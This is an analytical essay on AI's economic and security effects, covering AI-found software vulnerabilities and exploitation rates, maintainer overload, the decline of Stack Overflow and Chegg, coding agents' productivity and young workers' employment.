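VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), which uses a broader definition of exploitation, reached the less worrying conclusion that AI discovery had not yet led to a wave of AI-driven attacks. Between January and June, VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 495 vulnerabilities, equal to 1.4% of the number of new CVEs, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Only 14 of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery it could attribute to AI tools had been used in attacks.

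Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's list for the year had reached 1,363 by mid-November, still about 1.4% of all CVEs. If the two counts are comparable, the list grew by about 80 a month in the first half of the year and by nearly 200 a month afterwards. Even if the percentage stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total number of flaws doubles. CISA's much shorter catalogue of exploited flaws also grew faster. It gained 324 entries by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 of 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

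These counts can't show that AI caused the increase, but there is some direct evidence of attackers using AI. In May, Google identified for the first time a zero-day attack that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the attacker planned to use the attack widely and that Google's discovery may have prevented this.

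AI can also help attackers indirectly, by finding flaws that defenders then have to publish. Early in 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven days. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes this largely to the many research programmes that direct AI agents at the most sensitive parts of a system.

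### The race to install updates

Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck put the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. The effect on users depends on how quickly they update. Suppose that half of the users who still lack a fix install it in each 30-day period, or in each 7-day period if they are quick.

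| Attack begins after | Still exposed, slow updating | Still exposed, quick updating |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 6% | Almost 0% |
| 80 days | 16% | Almost 0% |
| 30 days | 50% | 5% |
| 7 days | 85% | 50% |
| 4 days | 91% | 67% |

When the delay before an attack falls from 120 days to 80, the attack reaches about two and a half times as many slow updaters. The number rises smoothly as the delay shortens, but attackers who get a few weeks faster can turn a manageable number of exposed machines into a majority. Organisations that update once a month have little time to respond.

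Organisations also can't install every update at once. In June, CISA ordered US federal agencies to set deadlines using four questions: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the most serious cases, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) similarly argues that severity scores are not enough to decide which updates come first. Sorting flaws this way lets an organisation ignore most of them, but only if it knows which software it runs and where.

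### The failures of October and November

Two groups of visible failures in the autumn could look like the breakdown these figures seem to point to. The first came in October, with a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and a series of site failures. The second came in mid-November, with outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others.

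The timing of outages alone is weak evidence of their causes. Attackers may have used a flaw, or an organisation may have broken its own systems by installing a fix too hastily. Big outages also have ordinary causes, such as a wrong setting or an expired security certificate. A fault at a shared supplier can make several otherwise unrelated organisations fail in the same week.

Hasty updates can cause abrupt failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update meant to help its software recognise new kinds of attack. The update was faulty, and because CrowdStrike sent it to all its customers at once, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost service.

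Some evidence counts against a general rush to patch in 2026. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a finding that by the middle of the year developers were fixing more flaws in each release but were not releasing updates more often. However, bigger updates are harder to test because they change more code at once, and attackers' growing speed gives organisations a reason to shorten their tests.

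Hurried patching may therefore plausibly have caused some of the autumn's outages, but confirming this would require evidence from each organisation. A convincing incident record would show that an update was installed shortly before the failure and that systems recovered once engineers removed it. The outage could be linked to AI only if the update also fixed a flaw that AI had found or that attackers were using AI to exploit. Without such records, neither group of failures can count as a case of smooth AI progress causing a breakdown.

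### How disclosure has changed

The clearest effect of AI on the disclosure of software flaws is overload. Reports can increase much faster than the hours maintainers have to handle them, and the queue of unfixed flaws has grown. The change was abrupt relative to the time maintainers had to respond. In 2026, the curl project had to change its rules three times, ending rewards, pausing reports and moving less serious flaws into public view.

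Serious flaws still reach the people who can fix them and users still get updates, so disclosure has not broken down. But it works worse than before for the thousands of findings awaiting review or repair. It has also reorganised. Private reporting made sense when a few experts found each flaw and secrecy could keep it from others for months. If many people with similar tools can find the same minor flaw, secrecy offers less protection and there is more reason to bring in outside help.

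Anthropic also changed its approach in October, opening its scanner to projects that choose to join. Maintainers get findings sooner but have to check them themselves. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much spare time they have. Of 45 supposed vulnerabilities in curl, 40 were not vulnerabilities, though 36 of those 40 were bugs that still needed attention.

So far there is no sign that overload has pushed projects into a second stable state that is hard to leave. Overload could plausibly make itself worse, since exhausted maintainers might quit and leave more work for the others. But when curl removed one source of work for a month, its maintainers recovered within days and later cleared the ordinary backlog. This is weak evidence because it comes from one project's pause, and volunteers elsewhere may already have quit without announcing it.

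Discoveries may eventually slow, because a program contains a limited number of flaws. Suppose a program has 300 hidden flaws. Each month, AI tools find 10% of those remaining, maintainers fix all the flaws found, and new code adds two more. The tools find 30 flaws in the first month, about 10 a month after a year and about 4 a month after two years. In the long run, they find about two a month, as many as new code adds. Stenberg mentions a similar suggestion, that discoveries will level off within a few years, as they did with *fuzzing*, an older technique that feeds a program random input until it crashes.

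The example assumes that the tools stay the same and that fixes keep up, and neither is true now. Each better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and developers are using AI to write more code. Until discoveries level off, the projects most at risk are those with many users and few maintainers.

### When a replacement is ready

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No single project could fix this problem. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies wrote that they had told the US government first and that there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the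 discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

A mistake in curl affects programs that use curl, and one release can correct it, but a weakness in a cryptographic method affects every product that uses it, however well the product's code is written. The usual remedy is to replace the method, which can take many years because both ends of a connection have to support the new one.

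In this case the replacement already existed. The US standards agency NIST had published its first *post-quantum* standards in August 2024, after an eight-year selection process. They were designed to protect data against future quantum computers, but they also provide a defence against this threat from AI, which few people had planned for. The two companies say their findings do not affect these standards. Both brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, and on 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up theirs.

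The secrecy is also easier to justify here than for a minor flaw in curl, because publishing the methods would help attackers long before most users could switch. But two companies reached these results separately, so others may too, and nobody knows how soon. New standards won't protect equipment that its owners can't update, or encrypted messages that someone has already copied and may later learn to read.

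## Stack Overflow and Chegg: when users leave together

Programmers have asked each other for help on the website Stack Overflow since 2008. They posted about 109,000 questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2026 they posted 969, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) from the German news site KIberblick. Stack Overflow's users had a reason to leave when other users left. Chegg, which sells homework help to students, also lost customers to AI, but those customers had very little reason to follow one another.

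### How one person can stop a cascade

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the standard model of a cascade in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In this model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does.

Suppose the 100 people in a crowd have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts to riot alone. That brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still riot, but nobody would join. The riot would end with one participant, although the average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

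An observer would probably conclude that the first crowd was angry and the second calm, although they are almost identical. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that this fragility depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. A little randomness in behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in thresholds and easier to predict. In the second crowd, the cascade restarts if just one person with a threshold of 2 acts a step too early.

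### When each departure makes a site worse

The same reasoning applies when users leave. A question-and-answer site needs people to ask questions and people to answer them, so it becomes less useful to each user as others leave.

Suppose each user gives the site a score with two parts. One is personal attachment, which is spread evenly across users from 0 to 100 points. The other is a bonus for having other users around, which is the same for everyone and proportional to the number of users who remain. Users leave when a chatbot scores higher than the site, and the chatbot gains 10 points a year.

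| Bonus when the site is full | First users leave when the chatbot reaches | Last users leave when it reaches | Length of the exodus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 years |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 5 years |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 2 years |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | All at once |

A larger bonus delays the first departures, because the chatbot has to beat a busy site, but users leave faster once they start. A site whose users depend heavily on each other can therefore look healthy until shortly before it empties. With a bonus of 120 there is also hysteresis, because nobody returns to the empty site until the chatbot's score falls below 100.

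### An experiment with planted minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small group can overturn an established habit in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They paid people in ten groups of 20 to agree on a linguistic norm, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. Once a group had agreed, people working for the researchers pushed for a different norm. Minorities below 25% of the group failed, but at 25%, or five people in a group of 20, most of the group quickly switched.

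This is good evidence that social thresholds exist, but 25% is not a general rule. The researchers planted the minority, whose members kept pushing the new norm no matter what the others did. According to Centola and colleagues' supplementary material, everyone in a group could interact with everyone else, which is not true of a large society. The norms were also arbitrary, so the majority lost nothing of value by switching. Programmers had a much stronger reason to change their habits, because the alternative was improving every few months.

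### A slide that got steeper

The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) published yearly totals from Stack Overflow's public database, which give these monthly averages:

| Period | New questions a month | Average yearly change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 182,000 | |
| 2018 | 156,000 | −7% |
| 2020 | 155,000 | −1% |
| 2022 | 111,000 | −15% |
| 2023 | 66,000 | −41% |
| 2024 | 33,000 | −49% |
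| 2025 | 9,100 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 1,800 | −81% |

Recent figures are approximate. The database leaves out deleted questions, and the count for July 2026 has ranged from 1,175 to 1,442 depending on when someone ran the query.

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. In its busiest month, March 2014, users posted about 207,000 questions. By November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, the monthly number had fallen by nearly half. A former contributor's essay, *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, blames stricter moderation. Newcomers often saw their questions closed within minutes as duplicates, and in 2018 the company admitted that many people found the site hostile. Others suggest that users had already asked most of the common questions.

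The earlier decline can't explain the size of the later drop, though. In 2026, users are posting around 1,000 questions a month. If the number had kept falling at the average rate of 2016 to 2022, about 8% a year, they would be posting around 80,000, or about 58,000 at the faster rate of 2020 to 2022.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow did not collapse in a single month. *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats*, by the pseudonymous programmer hopeseekr, lists every month up to the end of 2024, and the largest monthly fall after ChatGPT's release was 22%. Questions took ten months to halve and roughly another year to halve again, then halved more than twice in 2025. The decline was still abrupt for the site, which had lost half its new questions before it had settled how to deal with AI. Its moderators were on strike over the company's policy on AI-generated answers for much of the summer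 of 2023.

That strike makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI, as Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) gives the best early estimate. It compares Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. If activity fell further on Stack Overflow than on these sites, ChatGPT was the likely reason.

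ChatGPT reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by an estimated 16%. The drop seemed larger for programming languages with more training data, which also suggests that AI was the cause. The estimate averages over the first months after the release, when the models were weak by today's standards. It may also be too low, because some people on the comparison sites were probably using ChatGPT too.

### Whether departures caused more departures

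Either a cascade or better AI would explain why the decline sped up. Programmers gained much more capable coding agents in 2025, and each could have stopped asking questions regardless of what others did. As with the horses, the percentage losses can also grow because the remaining total is smaller.

Two studies looked at who left. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a preprint on seven communities in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. The preprint found that on the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half, while committed regulars barely changed their behaviour. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) covers a study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over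 17 months and found that the site's most respected users were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

Both patterns could contribute to a cascade of departures, because fewer newcomers today mean fewer experts later, and so worse answers for those who still ask. But neither finding shows that one person's departure caused another's. The feedback in the example is plausible for Stack Overflow, but nobody has measured its strength.

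### A public archive that has stopped growing

Stack Overflow's roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers are still online. At first, reading fell much less than writing. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?*, the company said in 2023 that its traffic was about 5% lower than the year before, while the number of questions had fallen by about 40%.

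Individual programmers have mostly gained from the change, because they now get answers in seconds without being criticized for asking. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents said they ask AI when they need an answer, and 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions.

When someone asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the answer stays in their chat history, where other people can't use it. On Stack Overflow, it could have helped anyone who later had the same problem, and readers could have added that it no longer worked in a newer version. KIberblick adds that AI models learned much of what they know about programming from these public exchanges, and that hardly any new ones cover the latest tools. It is an open question whether models can learn enough from manuals and code instead.

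The company disputes that it is dying. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it cites its products for businesses, the use of its archive to train and improve AI, and a new service through which AI agents share solutions. The company has reorganised, but the public site has come close to a breakdown in one of its main functions, because about 32 new questions a day are too few to record how a whole profession solves its problems.

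### Chegg's slower decline

Chegg's subscribers paid for access to worked solutions and tutoring. If a classmate cancelled, the solutions were just as useful to everyone else, so subscribers gained almost nothing from other people subscribing.

Chegg reported 5.0 million subscribers at the end of 2022, 8% more than a year earlier, and annual revenue of $767 million. On 1 May 2023 its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that student interest in ChatGPT had jumped since March and was now slowing the growth in new customers. Chegg forecast revenue of $175 million to $178 million for the next quarter, below the $193.6 million analysts had expected, according to Fortune (2023). The next day its shares fell 48%.

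Chegg's business had hardly changed. First-quarter revenue was $187.6 million, down 7% from a year before. Existing subscribers were staying, as Rosensweig stressed in remarks published in Fierce Network's *Chegg Announces 1Q Results, Impact of ChatGPT on Future Business* (2023). The early sign of trouble was in new sign-ups, just as it had been in the number of foals for the horse population.

The decline then accelerated. Chegg had about 3.2 million subscribers by early 2025. It cut 22% of its staff that May and another 45% in October. Quarterly revenue first fell below half its early 2023 level in the third quarter of 2025, more than two years after the share price had halved. A year later, quarterly revenue was down another 40%, to $46.5 million, and Rosensweig said that AI had "hit our business hard", according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40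 Million* (2026).

Chegg still exists and has $43.6 million in cash and investments. About a third of its revenue now comes from teaching job skills, and it has started a website to help students find internships. Many students have turned to general-purpose chatbots, often free ones, for homework help.

### Why the price fell in a day

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect for many years ahead. In the simplest formula,

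price = D / (r − g),

where *D* is the profit paid out per share next year, *r* is the yearly return that investors require, and *g* is the rate at which they expect the payment to grow for ever. Suppose *D* is $1 and *r* is 10%.

| Expected growth per year | Price |
|---|---|
| 8% | $50 |
| 5% | $20 |
| 0% | $10 |
| −10% | $5 |
| −30% | $2.50 |

If investors lower their growth forecast from 5% to zero, the price halves immediately, even though next year's profit is still $1. Companies with high expected growth are the most exposed, since lowering the forecast from 8% to 5% cuts the price by 60%.

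Investors can all change their expectations on the same day because they hear the same announcement, although some also copy one another. A falling share price is less dangerous to a company than a run is to a bank, because shareholders can't withdraw their money from the company and have to sell their shares to someone else. The fall in Chegg's share price took no cash out of the company, but it did make raising new money harder.

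According to CNBC headlines listed on Google News, Rosensweig called the reaction "extraordinarily overblown", and the shares rose 17% the day after the fall. In hindsight, investors had not been pessimistic enough. Higher Ed Dive reported that Chegg's shares had opened that week at $17.87, and FinancialContent's *Chegg, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:CHGG) Stock Quote* (2026) lists a closing price of $1.01 on 30 June 2026.

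But Chegg is a famous example partly because the fear came true. Shares in Pearson, the British education company, fell about 15% on the same day as Chegg's in 2023, yet by early 2025 they were well above their old level. A sudden fall in a share price shows that investors have changed their minds about a company, but they can be wrong.

In February 2026, investors sold shares across much of the software industry after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do legal, sales and financial work. On 3 February, a widely followed group of American software shares fell about 6%, and companies in software, financial services and asset management lost roughly $285 billion in market value. These investors were reacting to a product that might take customers later, whereas Chegg's investors had reacted to sign-ups that had already slowed.

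The sum may reflect slightly lower growth expectations rather than a belief that AI will replace software companies. Under the formula, lowering a company's expected growth from 5% a year to about 4.7% is enough to cut its price by 6%.

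## Programming work and the wider economy: a capability threshold meets slow adoption

The investors who sold software shares in February 2026 were guessing how AI agents would affect other companies. At the companies that build the agents, AI was already taking over most of the code writing. AI has advanced further in programming than in any other occupation, so programming gives the best evidence so far of how quickly a gain in capability changes work and how much of that change reaches the rest of the economy.

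### From helper to author in fifteen months

A *coding agent* uses an AI model to read a software project, change its files, run tests and try again when something fails. When Anthropic launched its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that went into Anthropic's products. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave about the same share for his company. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, had written no code for more than two months.

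Early agents were much less useful. METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (uncertainty range 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed AI had made them faster.

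METR started a second trial that August, with 57 programmers. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 newcomers, but the uncertainty ranges of both estimates include no effect. The real saving was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that gained the most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

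A simple calculation shows how the use of AI can change much faster than productivity. Suppose a piece of code takes 60 minutes to write by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and if the result is useless, the programmer still has to write the code. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time is

30 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes.

At a success rate of 30%, using the agent takes 72 minutes, 20% longer than working by hand. At 50% the two take the same time, and at 90% using the agent takes only 36 minutes. As the success rate rises from 49% to 51%, a programmer who knows these numbers switches from giving the agent no tasks to giving it all of them. The share of code written by AI then jumps from zero to about half, even though using the agent saves less than a minute per task.

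The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done, and reported shares can be unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and later called this "absolutely true" of Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that it was probably false in the ordinary sense.

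Still, a rise from a few percent to more than 80% in fifteen months is far faster than the spread of tractors or dial telephones. Other departments followed the programmers. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use its agent, Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. The article notes that all the figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. OpenAI says its legal, finance and recruiting departments made Codex their main AI tool around April 2026.

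These firms are unusual because they get new models first and their staff know how to use them. METR reports that in February 2026, Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes that programmers saved on GitHub, a website that stores much of the world's software. That figure covers only one product, but it suggests how far ahead Anthropic's programmers were of others in using AI.

### What the extra code produced

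Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. They matched each new user with a similarly active programmer from the same week one year earlier, because many current programmers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of the three kinds of tool at successive stages of making software.

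| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears before it reaches users. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to *weak links*, because people still have to review the code and prepare each release, and extra code is a poor substitute for their time. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code could not replace any human effort at the next stage. If code and human effort have equal weight in a single stage with this elasticity, doubling the code alone raises finished output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

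The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. More of the new apps failed to find even a small audience. This could mean the extra apps were bad, or that users need longer to discover good ones. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

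Results from inside companies are similar. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised the amount of code by 30%, but the increase in completed work was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for revision. The effect on code is smaller than in the GitHub study, probably because this estimate averages over everyone in a firm, including people who hardly used the tools.

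AI research shows the same gap between code and results. By May 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. After 11 weeks with access to internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

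A twofold acceleration is still large for a process with bottlenecks, and those bottlenecks may be easing. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If agents become good at reviewing code and choosing experiments as well as writing programs, the bottlenecks measured in early 2026 will no longer limit the whole process.

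### Fewer young people hired

The most detailed employment data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these data to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

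They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

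Firms did this mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. That matters for judging how abrupt the change was, because hiring, like horse breeding, can fall much faster than total employment. Suppose firms recruit everyone at 22 and keep them at least until they turn 26. If firms permanently cut recruitment by 20% in November 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 would be 13% lower by July 2025 and 18% lower by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured gaps of 15% and 19% at those dates.

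This example shows that a steadily widening gap could come from an abrupt change in hiring. It doesn't show that firms made such a cut, and one that early would be hard to blame on AI, since ChatGPT appeared only that month. The example also weakens one argument for AI as the cause, which is that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). A lasting cut in hiring would have that effect whatever caused it.

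The researchers have stronger evidence than the timing. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Job losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. However, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education and is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. They describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. Administrative data from the US Census Bureau show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

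Studies of whole labour markets have found little effect from AI. In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that the faster change began before the release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to payroll records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2%. Both studies predate the agents of 2026. Chen and Stratton used more recent data and ruled out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9% at firms that adopted agents. For engineers alone, they could only rule out a fall of more than 13.8%, so a substantial loss of programming jobs remains possible.

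### Why the effects may take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that we should expect small effects on employment even while AI progresses rapidly. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool, and that its large economic effects will take decades because every stage between a new method and its widespread use has a speed limit. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

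*Invention* produces new methods and more capable models. Real-world conditions limit the speed of some of this work. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, needs data from real roads and can collect it only as fast as the cars can drive safely.

*Innovation* turns models into products. A model that usually gives the right answer may still be too unreliable to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

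*Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the product's wider spread, which often requires organisations to change how they work. In an example from Jotwell, a legal review journal, building a better legal research tool on a new model is innovation, while getting law firms to use it widely is diffusion. Electric motors brought factories little extra output for decades, until owners rebuilt their plants around many small motors in place of one large engine, a change they would have needed to make even with better motors.

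This last point makes the argument more robust than a claim that AI will stop improving, because if reorganisation sets the pace, a model twice as capable does not halve the time adoption takes. Evidence from software supports this. Programmers got much better tools within a year, but firms still finished about as much work as before because people had to review the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay treated AI as a tool that could be controlled without drastic changes in policy. By November 2026 their position had shifted somewhat. With Rishi Bommasani, they now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that adapting will require dramatic institutional change. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they treat a bottleneck as a problem to solve. For example, if AI can find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, they want to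 speed up the trials, not just predict that medicine will change slowly.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

The slow-diffusion case is weakest in assuming that each improvement will meet the same resistance. A hospital that wants to use an AI system may spend years on approvals, training and access to its records. After that, it can replace the model with a better one in an afternoon. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) calls this an overhang of adoption. Leicht was writing about progress that resumes after a pause, but the reasoning also applies to steady progress. After a decade of slow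 adoption, thousands of organisations could be connected to AI systems that do little, and one upgrade could then take all of those systems past a threshold at once.

### If people fill the gaps

Some writers give a more general reason to expect no sudden handover. Suppose an industry's work consists of 100 tasks, and AI can do five of them while people do the other 95. Later AI can do 15, and people do 85. Work speeds up as AI does more of the tasks, but there is no single day when it takes over from people.

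The argument is right about the day, but arithmetic shows that the effects can still be very uneven. If AI makes a share *s* of the work instant, and people spend all their time on the rest, output per person rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

The table assumes that AI automates another 10% of the original work each year. The last column also assumes that people have to check everything AI does, and that checking a task takes a tenth of the time they once needed to do it.

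| Year | Share automated | Output per person, no checking | Output per person, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

If the AI's work needs no checking, the first year of automation raises output per person by 11% and the ninth doubles it, although AI takes over the same amount of work each year. With checking, output can never rise more than tenfold, so it no longer grows without limit at the end, but the later years still bring much larger gains than the early ones.

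Employment depends on how much more customers buy. If there is no checking and demand grows by 15% a year, employment is slightly higher after five years than at the start, even though half the work is automated. It then falls by almost two-thirds over the next four years. Demand growth of 15% can make up for an 11% gain in productivity but not for a doubling. Throughout, people do the work that machines can't, as horses did for most of the age of steam, and nobody could predict the later fall from the first five years of employment figures.

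Real work is unlikely to follow such a neat schedule. The last tasks are usually the hardest to automate, so progress from 90% to 99% might take much longer than a year, which would spread out the steep part. Filling the gaps also requires people who can do the remaining work. A firm that no longer needs beginners for routine programming may want more reviewers, but beginners lack the experience for that job. If the firm stops hiring beginners, it will eventually run short of reviewers.

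Economists often analyse the last tasks with an *O-ring model*, which Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of all the tasks together, just as the example of the 100-step job multiplies the chances of success at each step. If a product takes ten tasks and workers do each at 90% quality, the result reaches only 35% of its potential value. Once machines do nine of the tasks perfectly and a worker still does the tenth at 90%, it reaches 90%.

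The remaining worker has become more important. Doing that one task perfectly would have added about 4 percentage points to the product's value at the start, and would now add 10. Firms therefore have a reason to pay more for the last human tasks as they automate the others. The higher value also gives AI developers a reason to automate those last tasks, so a bottleneck can protect workers' pay for years and then disappear.

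### When wages rise and then collapse

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh worked out what this could mean for wages in their 2024 paper "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI". In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and technology automates the simpler ones first. People can do every task, including the automated ones. Automation pushes wages up by raising total output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks.

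A small version of the model has one worker and a fixed stock of nine machines, each of which can do as much of an automated task as the worker. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 68% | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

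The wage more than quadruples and then falls back to its starting level, while output keeps growing. At 90% automation, the worker receives a tenth of what the economy produces.

The collapse is complete when the automated share of tasks reaches

*K* / (*K* + *L*),

where *K* is the number of machines and *L* the number of workers. Below that level, machines are plentiful in the automated tasks, and workers are scarce in the others and well paid. Above it, too few tasks are left to occupy everyone. Some people have to work on automated tasks, where they compete directly with machines, and competition between workers brings everyone's wage down to what a machine earns for the same work.

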